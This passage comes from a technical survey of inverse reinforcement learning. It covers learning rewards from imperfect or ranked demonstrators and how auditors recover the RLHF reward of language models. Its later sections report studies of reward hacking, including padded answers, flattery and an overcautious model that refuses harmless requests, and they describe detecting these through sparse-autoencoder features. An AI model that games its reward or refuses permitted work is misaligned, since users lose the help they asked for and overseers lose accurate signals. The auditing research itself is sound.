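All this assumes one perfect expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the case where every demonstrator may be flawed. Each demonstrator k has a stated upper bound ε_k on its suboptimality. A reward is compatible with demonstrator k if, under that reward, no policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε_k. The feasible reward set contains the rewards compatible with every demonstrator.

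Kim and colleagues average returns over the starting states and multiply them by 1 − γ. They also require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, which keeps every shortfall between 0 and 1.

A new demonstrator cannot enlarge the intersection. It shrinks the intersection exactly when some reward still in it would make the new demonstrator worse than stated, which nearly restates the definition. The paper also gives a sufficient condition that is easier for an observer to check. Let α be the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let N be the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. The intersection shrinks if the new demonstrator's stated shortfall is below α/N.

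The proof constructs a reward that assigns 1/N to every pair visited so far and 0 to all others. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the set. The new demonstrator falls short of optimal by α/N under it, so a stated shortfall below α/N excludes it. This condition is demanding. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, its stated shortfall must be below 0.2/50 = 0.004. A larger value may still shrink the set, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

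The set of feasible rewards can shrink without getting closer to the right ones. Kim and colleagues measure how badly the truly optimal policy could do under a reward that is still feasible. They prove two bounds on this, both assuming that the stated shortfalls don't exclude any of the rewards they want to recover.

The first bound depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour. Under any feasible reward, the optimal agent's shortfall is at most the average stated shortfall of any mixture of demonstrators plus the distance between that mixture's use of time and the optimal agent's. For example, if a mixture spends 5% of its time differently from the optimal agent (a distance of 0.1) and has an average stated shortfall of 0.02, the bound is 0.12.

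The second bound doesn't require a nearly optimal demonstrator. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy d* falls short by more than δ. (δ is now a tolerance for the remaining error, and d stands for the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair.) Suppose there is also a right reward r′, under which d* is optimal, and a demonstrator d_k whose shortfall under r′ is within δ of the stated limit ε_k. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is

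shortfall of d* under r̃ + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + shortfall of d_k under r′.

The first term is more than δ and the last is at least ε_k − δ. If the middle term is positive, the total exceeds ε_k, so the demonstrator rules out r̃. The middle term is positive when switching from r′ to r̃ benefits the optimal agent more than it benefits the demonstrator. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the remaining error is at most δ, and for any positive δ a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to reach this bound.

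Accurate shortfalls alone don't ensure this. Suppose the observer of the two-state environment sees only two demonstrators, one who always stays and one who always moves, both starting in state 1. Under the staying reward, each has a return of 0 when 1 is possible, so "at most 1 worse" is exactly right for both. Yet a reward of 0.5 for staying in state 1, and 0 for everything else, also satisfies both bounds. Under that reward, the demonstrator who always stays is optimal, and the policy of moving to state 2 and staying there earns nothing. The bound "at least 1 worse" would exclude it.

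The conditions of both theorems depend on the optimal agent's behaviour, which the observer hasn't seen, so the observer can't check them from the demonstrations alone. Even complete success only guarantees that every remaining reward makes the optimal policy optimal. The remaining rewards can still differ by potential shaping, and they include the constant reward, which passes every upper-bound test.

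To avoid the constant reward, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. This choice is a heuristic, much like Ng and Russell's. They also show how to add evidence that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin. Any positive margin excludes the constant reward, and margins add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3.

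### Portals and tool calls

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where the best route to the goal depends on knowing where the portals lead. In the first case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the second, each knew only a single, different portal. The comparison method was maximum-entropy IRL. The scores below show how far the optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

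| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Stated shortfalls | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Stated shortfalls | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because no demonstrator performed well alone. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the result depends on the baseline policy to exclude such rewards. The stated shortfall was 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew all 20. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work with a rough common setting, but it doesn't test what accurate individual shortfalls would add.

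In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model succeeded if it scored a fully correct answer above one with a wrong tool name. The method based on stated shortfalls succeeded 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that they give for a constant reward.

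Some of this advantage may come from the baseline, which was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. This gave the method information that the placeholder was bad, while maximum entropy treated it mostly as something demonstrators liked to write. Real demonstrators' mistakes are more varied and harder to list in advance.

### Learning from a ranking

Ranking demonstrations requires less information than giving each one a numerical score. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a neural network that gives each state a reward, then trains an agent on that reward.

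The aim of using ranked demonstrations was to outperform the demonstrator. Standard IRL fits a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce their faults. With a ranking, the learner can instead see which features become more common as performance improves and pursue them further than any demonstrator did.

A dozen demonstrations give few pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short excerpts and labels each pair according to the ranking of the full demonstrations. Some labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good stretch. In the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also never let the excerpt from the better run start earlier than the other one, which makes the network more likely to reward progress through the game.

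They used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and hid the score from the reward network. Results for T-REX are averages from the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

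This result was striking in 2019 because the two imitation methods in the comparison mostly did worse than the average demonstration. In two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, robots trained with T-REX also travelled further than in the best demonstration, at every level of demonstration quality. In a third task, Ant, T-REX did worse than the demonstrator when it was trained on the better demonstrations.

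High scores didn't always mean that the learned reward was right. On Q*bert, where T-REX had its largest gain, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly once play was better than the demonstrations. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. On Pong, the network learned to assign higher rewards to long games than to winning ones.

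T-REX didn't need a perfect ranking. On Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Paid online workers ranked pairs of Atari demonstrations with 63% to 88% accuracy, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Brown and colleagues also ranked a learning agent's attempts in the order they were made, assuming that later attempts were better. In most of the robot tasks, the results were comparable to those from true rankings.

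### When can a learner outdo its demonstrators?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a sufficient condition for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward, and let f be the largest difference in discounted feature counts between the truly best policy and the one the learner ends up with. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations when their average shortfall exceeds

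f + 2e/(1 − γ).

This condition is easier to satisfy when the demonstrator is worse. With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, the second term is 2, so the demonstrations must fall short by more than 2.

The condition is far from necessary. Suppose the staying reward is true and the learner infers the arriving reward. Then e is 2 and the second term is 8, although no policy in the two-state environment can fall short by more than 2. The learner would still behave perfectly, because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

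Brown and colleagues also argue that rankings reduce the ambiguity quickly. If each comparison cuts the space of feature weights at random, seven are enough to remove 99% of it. They acknowledge that nobody can draw such random comparisons in practice, and real ones can remove much less, as in the two-state environment. If the reward there is θ₁ times the staying reward plus θ₂ times the arriving reward, every comparison of policies that start in state 1 depends only on whether θ₁ + θ₂ is positive. The first comparison therefore removes half the possible weights, and later ones remove no more.

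Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), produces a ranking without a judge:

1. It fits a behaviour-cloning policy to the demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy with increasing amounts of random action.
3. It ranks the resulting trajectories by how little noise they contain, and passes them to T-REX.

In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX did better than standard imitation methods and could significantly surpass the demonstrator. Its comparisons come from the assumption that demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that noise makes them steadily worse.

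The demonstrator that always stays breaks this assumption. Starting in state 1, it earns 0 under the staying reward, whereas an agent that chooses at random earns 0.25 because it sometimes reaches state 2. D-REX would rank the noiseless runs highest and learn that staying in state 1 is good. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates how performance changes with noise instead of relying on the ranking alone, and reports an average improvement of 87.5% over D-REX on three robotics tasks. This strongly suggests that the fixed assumption hurts performance even on ordinary tasks.

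### Outvoted by poor demonstrators

Kim and colleagues give two small counterexamples, one to maximum-entropy estimators and one to ranking. The first has one state and two actions, and action 1 is better. A good demonstrator almost always takes action 1, and many poor ones always take action 2. The maximum-entropy estimator assigns each demonstrator a reliability β in advance, based on the demonstrator's stated shortfall.

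Suppose a good demonstrator with β = 10 takes the better action, action 1, 99% of the time, while 20 poor demonstrators with β = 1 always take action 2. With equal amounts of data from each demonstrator, the estimated reward is higher for action 2 by about 0.22. Under the noise rule, even a poor demonstrator chooses the better action more often than the worse one. Demonstrators who always take the worse action violate this assumption, so enough of them will reverse the estimate.

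Stating how far each demonstrator may fall short avoids the problem. A bound of "at most 1 worse" for the poor demonstrators excludes nothing, so they have no influence however many there are. A bound of "at most 0.01 worse" for the good demonstrator means that action 2 can be better by no more than about 0.01.

The counterexample to ranking has three actions. A good demonstrator takes action 1, two mediocre ones nearly always take action 2, and a bad one takes action 3. The estimator receives three comparisons, in which the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones each beat the bad one. If the rewards must add up to 1, the estimator assigns all the reward to action 2, because two comparisons favour that action and only one favours action 1.

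This example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones. If both were included, the same estimator would put the whole reward on action 1. Kim and colleagues' method receives the good demonstrator's shortfall of zero as an input, which effectively supplies the answer. The example shows the risk of incomplete rankings, but it is weak evidence about which calculation is better when both have the same information. Demonstrators who are equally good at different things, such as those who each knew one portal, are a better argument for stated shortfalls, because a strict ranking can't describe them.

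### Where would the shortfalls come from?

A demonstrator's shortfall is measured in units of the reward that the observer is trying to infer. The observer can't work it out from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't reveal the reward's scale. If time were all that mattered, the observer could calculate a racing driver's shortfall from lap times. But an observer with a reliable score for whole performances already knows a good deal about the reward, and needs IRL mainly to find out which steps contributed to the score.

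Poiani and colleagues suggest three indirect sources of upper bounds. A weaker demonstrator may be optimal for slightly different transition probabilities, or for a different discount factor γ′, or its policy may be close to the expert's. For a different discount factor, the bound is

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 10, the largest possible shortfall, so the bound excludes nothing. A bound derived from the closeness of the two policies holds for every reward of the permitted size, so it can't rule any of them out.

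When the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This requires some other measure of good performance. They leave better ways of choosing the values to future work.

Other researchers estimate each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) does this within maximum-entropy IRL. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model every demonstrator as a mixture of an optimal and a suboptimal policy, and estimate each person's proportion of optimal steps, α. Their procedure can return 1 − α instead of α and label good steps as bad, so they ask an expert to check a few steps. One answer is usually enough. This ambiguity resembles the one raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's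 anti-rational agent, and resolving it also requires outside information.

In simulations where α ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, with α between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to between 0.03 and 0.13, and the estimates tended to be too high. The simulated data came from the kind of mixture the method assumes, so real demonstrators would probably be harder to assess. Even a perfect estimate of α would not measure a demonstrator's shortfall in reward, because knowing that someone errs in one step out of ten doesn't tell us how much reward each error loses.

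An upper bound that is too loose only wastes information, but one that is too strict excludes the true reward. If an observer is told that the demonstrator who always stays is at most 0.6 worse, when the real figure is 1, the gap in state 1 can be no more than 0.3, which rules out both the staying and the arriving reward. The feasible set is never empty, because the constant reward satisfies any set of upper bounds, so the observer gets no warning of the error.

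A lower bound does harm when it overstates the gap. Here, "at least 0.6 worse" would be harmless, but "at least 1.5 worse" would exclude the true reward. Lower bounds can also expose some mistakes, because the constant reward no longer fits every case. If someone states that a demonstrator is at least 1 worse than the expert, and the two turn out to follow the same policy, no reward fits and the observer knows the statement was wrong.

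## Recovering the reward of a trained language model

In Kim and colleagues' tool-call experiment, a language model learned to score demonstrators' answers. A language model can also be the demonstrator. Developers usually train language models in part by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. An auditor can treat the trained model's replies as demonstrations and try to infer the reward from them.

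This may seem pointless, since the developers chose the reward model themselves. But outsiders seldom have access to it, and even the developers can't be sure what their model learned from it. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, for example, training may produce a model that pads every answer. This is a case of reward hacking, where a model earns a higher score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, argue that audits should look at a model's objective, because its outputs alone may not reveal such shortcuts. (The auditor still infers the objective from outputs, so the benefit depends on how well the inferred reward generalises to other prompts.)

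### The log-ratio reward

The simplest approach treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action that ends the episode, so there are no later states to value and no discount factor.

During RLHF, the language model usually pays a penalty for departing from the base model, which is the version that existed before this stage of training. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

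Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the base model and the sums run over all possible replies y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so it plays the part of the noise level λ in earlier sections, not of the reliability β in the exponential rule.

To find the best π, let Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best π is therefore

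π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x), with c(x) = β log Z(x).

Apart from the term c(x), the reward for a reply depends only on how much more likely training made that reply. This is Cao and colleagues' result for a noisy expert, in the case where there is no next state and the base model replaces a uniform choice. The term c(x) is what remains of potential shaping, because without a next state the shaping term is just −Φ(x).

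We can turn the two states of the worked example into two prompts, with "stay" and "move" as the possible replies. Suppose the base model gives each reply half the time, β is 1, and training uses the arriving reward:

| Prompt and reply | Trained model | Log-ratio | c(x) | Arriving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 27% | −0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1, move | 73% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2, stay | 88% | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0 |
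| 2, move | 12% | −1.43 | −0.57 | −2 |

Within each prompt, the log-ratios differ by the correct amounts, 1 and 2. Comparing them between prompts is misleading, because the highest log-ratio belongs to staying in prompt 2, while the only reply with a positive reward is moving in prompt 1.

The auditor can tell the two rewards apart only because each reply ends the episode. The staying reward would then produce different behaviour, as it did on the last step before a deadline. If replies led to further turns, as actions do in the original environment, both rewards would produce the same behaviour, and the differences an auditor inferred from the one-step formula would match neither reward. The studies below avoid this problem by scoring single replies, but it would matter for a model trained on long conversations or tasks with many steps.

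### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the log-ratio formula to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method substitutes the formula into the Bradley–Terry model. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The log-odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ become

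β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)].

Training adjusts the language model's own probabilities until these log-odds fit people's choices. This is an ordinary classification problem and needs no reinforcement learning.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can use the same formula to compute a reward, up to c(x) and β, without fitting anything. But this reward contains no information beyond those probabilities. Every model is optimal for its own log-ratio, however it was trained, just as every noisy policy is optimal for λ log π. Fitting a separate reward function is useful only if that function is easier to inspect than the models, or generalises to prompts that the auditor hasn't tried.

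### Contrasting the trained model with the base model

An auditor who can't read the probabilities may still be able to collect replies from both models. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward to such replies with a method called contrastive IRL. For each prompt, the method mixes one reply from the trained model with K replies from the base model and trains a network to pick out the trained model's reply.

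Before looking at the replies, each is equally likely to be the one from the trained model. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is reply i is proportional to π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x), which equals exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β)/Z(x). All the replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x) and it cancels:

P(reply i is from the trained model) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/β).

The cancellation matters in practice because nobody could compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible reply. With enough data, a network that does this task as well as possible must have learned r/β plus some constant for each prompt. For example, suppose the replies to prompt 2 are one "stay" and one "move". The "stay" comes from the trained model 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2, which is the true difference in reward.

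With K = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so researchers often call the trained model's reply "preferred" and the base model's reply "rejected". But the label records only which model wrote each reply, not a judgement of which is better, and the trained model sometimes writes the worse one. In prompt 2, the trained model says "stay" and the base model "move" in 44% of pairs, the reverse happens in 6%, and the replies are the same in the other half. The reversed pairs are correctly labelled, and the method needs them because the ratio of 44 to 6 gives the reward difference of 2.

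### What the contrast leaves unknown

Because c(x) can differ for every prompt, the auditor can't compare rewards between prompts. From the replies, the auditor may learn that training rewarded refusing a dangerous request more than answering it, but not whether it rewarded that refusal more than a good answer to a harmless question.

The penalty strength β is also unknown unless the developers disclose it, so the contrast gives reward differences only in units of β, as with λ for a noisy expert. Beigi and colleagues drop β partway through their derivation and conclude, too strongly, that these differences are uniquely identified.

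The derivation also assumes that training reached its optimum. If training on the arriving reward stopped when the model said "move" to prompt 1 only 62% of the time, instead of 73%, the auditor would infer a difference of 0.5 instead of 1. A shortfall of the same proportion everywhere would look like a larger β, but a greater shortfall on rare prompts would distort the inferred reward. The value of 0.5 still fairly describes what training instilled, but not the reward the developers used.

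The log-ratio also measures only what training changed. If the base model and the trained model both flatter users in 90% of their replies, the log-ratio for flattery is zero, though an auditor might still care about it.

Bou and colleagues try to show how ambiguous the reward is by inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, start with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and update it on pairs of replies from the trained and base models. They fix the constant that converts rewards into probabilities, so the scale of the reward is again an assumption.

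They interpret a narrower distribution as evidence of less ambiguity, but their approximation can hide ambiguity because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always occur together, so the replies reveal only the sum of their weights. In a simple Gaussian version of this case, with a starting variance of 1, the approximation can give each weight a variance of 0.01 when the correct figure is about 0.5.

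### Models trained to avoid toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether IRL could recover a known reward. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear reward on the base model's internal representation of each text, so that non-toxic texts would score higher than toxic ones. The loss gave extra weight to cases where a toxic text scored higher. They used 1,500 online comments for fitting and 500 for testing, half of them toxic.

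The highest reported accuracy in predicting human labels is 85%. According to an appendix, the reward recovered for the larger model correctly classified 95% of the toxic test comments and 74% of the non-toxic ones, an average of about 85%. The reward recovered for the smaller model correctly classified 50% of the toxic comments and 99% of the non-toxic ones.

For an audit, the recovered reward's agreement with the classifier used to train the model matters more. For the larger model, the two agreed on only 72% of test comments. In about half of the disagreements, the recovered reward matched the human label and the classifier didn't. The recovered reward therefore detects toxicity fairly well but doesn't closely match the reward used in training.

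The choice of data may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues say their method learns from perfect demonstrations, and they seem to have used the labelled comments as substitutes for ideal outputs before and after training. If so, human labels supplied much of the information, and the result is weak evidence of what an auditor could learn from a real model's replies.

The same study includes models whose RLHF had failed, leaving the toxicity of their outputs almost unchanged. The recovered rewards correctly classified 0% of toxic test comments as toxic for the smaller model and 18% for the larger. An auditor who assumed that training had reached its optimum would conclude that the developers hardly cared about toxicity.

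Joselowitz and colleagues also found different rewards that classified the comments about equally well. They kept the reward from each of the 60 rounds of a training run and compared eight with high scores. Some gave especially high rewards to non-toxic text, while others gave especially low rewards to toxic text. The researchers interpret these differences as reflecting different human preferences, which the user can choose between.

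I doubt that interpretation because their loss depends only on differences in score. Adding a constant to every score turns a reward for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which reply is better, so much of the variation may be meaningless. Successive rounds of one run also don't show how much independent runs would differ.

The undetermined constant may also have lowered the accuracy figures. The reward for the smaller model averaged about 11 on non-toxic comments and 1 on toxic ones. With a cut-off at zero, a toxic comment with the average reward would be classified as non-toxic, which could explain why this reward failed to identify half of the toxic comments.

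As a further test, they retrained the models with the recovered rewards and measured how often the results produced toxic text:

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the original reward | RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward was clearly useful for the smaller model. The result for the larger model is weak evidence that the recovered reward is useful, because the original reward barely reduced that model's toxicity and so was easy to match.

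A simpler experiment in the same paper tested what negative examples add. A model completed sentences with a toxic or non-toxic adjective, and Joselowitz and colleagues varied the mix of examples used to recover the reward. With no toxic examples, the recovered reward's precision (the share of its positive classifications that were right) was 64%. Adding toxic examples raised precision to as much as 74%, but adding more non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse. The researchers suggest that the extra non-toxic examples were too similar to be informative.

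### Stricter constraints for "failures"

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, propose a method that concentrates on "failures", meaning pairs that the current fitted reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. These are different from failed demonstrations, and the set of them changes as the fit improves.

Failure-aware IRL adds a second reward term that it trains only on failures. It can identify these from the scores alone, as pairs whose difference in score falls below a threshold. If toxicity labels are available, it can also flag texts whose score has the wrong sign. In the maximum-margin version, the trained model's reply must normally outscore the base model's by a margin M, and by a larger margin for failures. In the maximum-entropy version, which resembles the Bradley–Terry fit, failures get more weight or a lower temperature (a sharper conversion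 of scores into probabilities). The extra weight starts at 10 and decays during training.

In the simplest version of a theorem by Patel and colleagues, the reward is θ·h(y), a weighted sum of the features h(y) of a reply y. Each pair of replies requires θ·d ≥ 0, where d is the difference in features between the trained model's reply and the base model's. Each failure also requires θ·d ≥ M for some positive M. The theorem states that these constraints shrink the set of feasible rewards, and Patel and colleagues conclude that failures reduce the ambiguity about the reward.

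Requiring the trained model's reply to be better by M does make the set smaller, as would any requirement that some of its members fail. But the replies don't show that this requirement is true, because the analyst picks M. The requirement is like the statement "at least 1 worse" about a demonstrator, except that it doesn't come from anyone who knew the demonstrator.

A made-up margin can exclude the true reward. Suppose the candidate rewards in prompt 2 are θ times the staying reward, and the true θ is 1. "Stay" then beats "move" by θ, so the ordinary constraint allows any θ of 0 or more. A margin of 1.5 requires θ to be at least 1.5, which excludes the true reward but still allows θ = 2 and θ = 100.

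The margin also excludes less than it seems to. If a reward ranks every pair strictly in the required order, multiplying it by a large enough number will meet any margin, so the only rankings lost are those with a tie on a failure pair. Since the scale was already unknown, the auditor has learned very little. According to an appendix to the paper, the diameter and volume of the set strictly decrease, but a set that allows rewards of any size has an infinite diameter both before and after. If the analyst limits the size of θ, the margin does exclude some strict rankings, including those under which two replies are almost equally good.

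Reversed pairs cause a worse problem. A model trained on the arriving reward sometimes answers "move" to prompt 2 when the base model answers "stay". Pairs of both kinds together require the two answers to have equal reward. If the pairs also require a positive margin over failures, no reward function satisfies them.

The maximum-entropy version can handle reversed pairs, but giving them extra weight distorts the result. Counting them twice lowers the inferred difference from 2 to 1.3, and counting them more than about seven times reverses its sign. Letting the weight decay presumably limits this distortion. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat a real ambiguity as an error.

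The proof for the maximum-entropy version compares the sets of rewards whose loss is below a fixed threshold. Putting more weight on failures raises the loss and shrinks this set, but doubling the entire loss would do the same without changing which reward fits best. The proof also wrongly assumes that lowering the temperature always raises the loss. This is false for pairs the reward ranks correctly. For such a pair with a reward difference of 1, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13.

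Finally, shrinking the set can increase both the variance between runs and the distance from the true reward, although Patel and colleagues infer that it can't. Suppose ten runs give a difference of 1 eight times, 2 once and 4 once, with a variance of 0.84. A margin of 2 leaves only the values 2 and 4, whose variance is 1. If the true difference is 1, both remaining values are also further from it than most of the original ones.

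### What the failure-aware experiments support

The experiments can still show that the method is useful. Patel and colleagues trained four small models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, again with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They collected 20,000 pairs of replies for each model. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the probability that a random non-toxic text scores higher than a random toxic one. The STARC distance measures how far the recovered reward is from the true one after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

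| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from scores | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from scores | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

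Patel and colleagues' own distance figures show that the failure-aware method without labels ended further from the true reward than standard IRL, and that all four failure-aware versions varied more between runs. Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer to the true reward, as one would expect if the labels were new evidence and the stricter constraints were not. These figures contradict the paper's claims that the version without labels came closest and that learning from failures reduced the variation between runs.

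The method did produce a better toxicity detector. The maximum-entropy version without labels classified about 82% of 10,000 human-labelled comments correctly, compared with 77% for standard maximum-entropy IRL. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on the recovered rewards, 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

Focusing on difficult pairs therefore seems to help with classification and retraining, at least for this task. The advantage disappeared when few pairs had a toxic reply from the base model and a non-toxic one from the trained model, and the method sometimes did slightly worse than standard IRL. Many "failures" there are probably pairs of equally harmless replies.

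### Looking for reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues applied contrastive IRL to a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They trained it separately on five existing reward models and tried to reconstruct each one from 50,000 contrasts with the base model. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, and the two rewards gave the same result in 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. The paper's introduction lists the correlation as at least 0.89 for all five, which is inconsistent with these results.

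This is considerably better than the 72% agreement in Joselowitz and colleagues' study, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrasts to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off. Any correlation across different prompts would also depend on c(x), which the contrast doesn't determine, so a high value there would reflect how the network happens to generalise.

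They then trained the base model again, using the reconstructed reward, and compared the result with the original trained model:

| Model | Divergence from the original trained model | Score on the true reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18% |
| Imitation of the trained model's replies | 0.044 | 3.78 | 39% |
| Training on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48% |
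| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 50% |
| Original trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

GPT-4 judged the win rates. The reconstructed reward recovered about 94% of the improvement in the true score. The small divergence is less impressive than it looks because the base model was already close to the trained one by this measure. Direct preference optimisation, with the trained model's replies labelled as preferred, did slightly better without a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues expected this, and argue that a separate reward is still useful because an auditor can inspect it.

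To do this, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The reconstructed reward is then approximately the sum of these features' contributions. The auditor supplies examples of hacked replies, which earn a high reward for bad behaviour. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

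The method flagged 22 features in a model biased towards long answers. GPT-4o's descriptions of these features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. In an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features, linked to refusals, hedging and talk of safety. Across three kinds of hacking, the combined contribution of the flagged features separated hacked replies from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. The original reward model's score reached 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules such as measuring length reached 0.58 to 0.79.

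Penalising the suspicious features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour as their descriptions suggest.

The method still depends on someone recognising the hacking first. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 500 labelled examples and acknowledge that this limits its use against hacking that nobody anticipated. The reconstructed reward covers everything that training encouraged, good and bad, and the labels show which parts are bad.

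The unknown c(x) could also mislead the search for suspicious features. Suppose most hacked examples answer medical questions. The network can add the same amount to every reply to a medical question, and a feature that carries this amount could look suspicious even though it doesn't affect which reply the model prefers. Comparing hacked and normal replies to the same prompts would avoid this, because c(x) would cancel again.

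## What a partly identified reward can be used for

An auditor who doesn't know c(x) can still predict which of two replies to the same prompt a language model will favour. So whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the auditor uses the reward for.

### When is the evidence enough?

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Just as they treat a source of evidence as a function f of the reward, they treat a use as a function g, whose output is whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The evidence is enough for the use if, for any two rewards,

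f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

All the rewards that fit the evidence then give the same result, so the observer can pick any of them. For example, confusing the reward for staying with the reward for arriving does no harm to planning unless state 1's transitions change.

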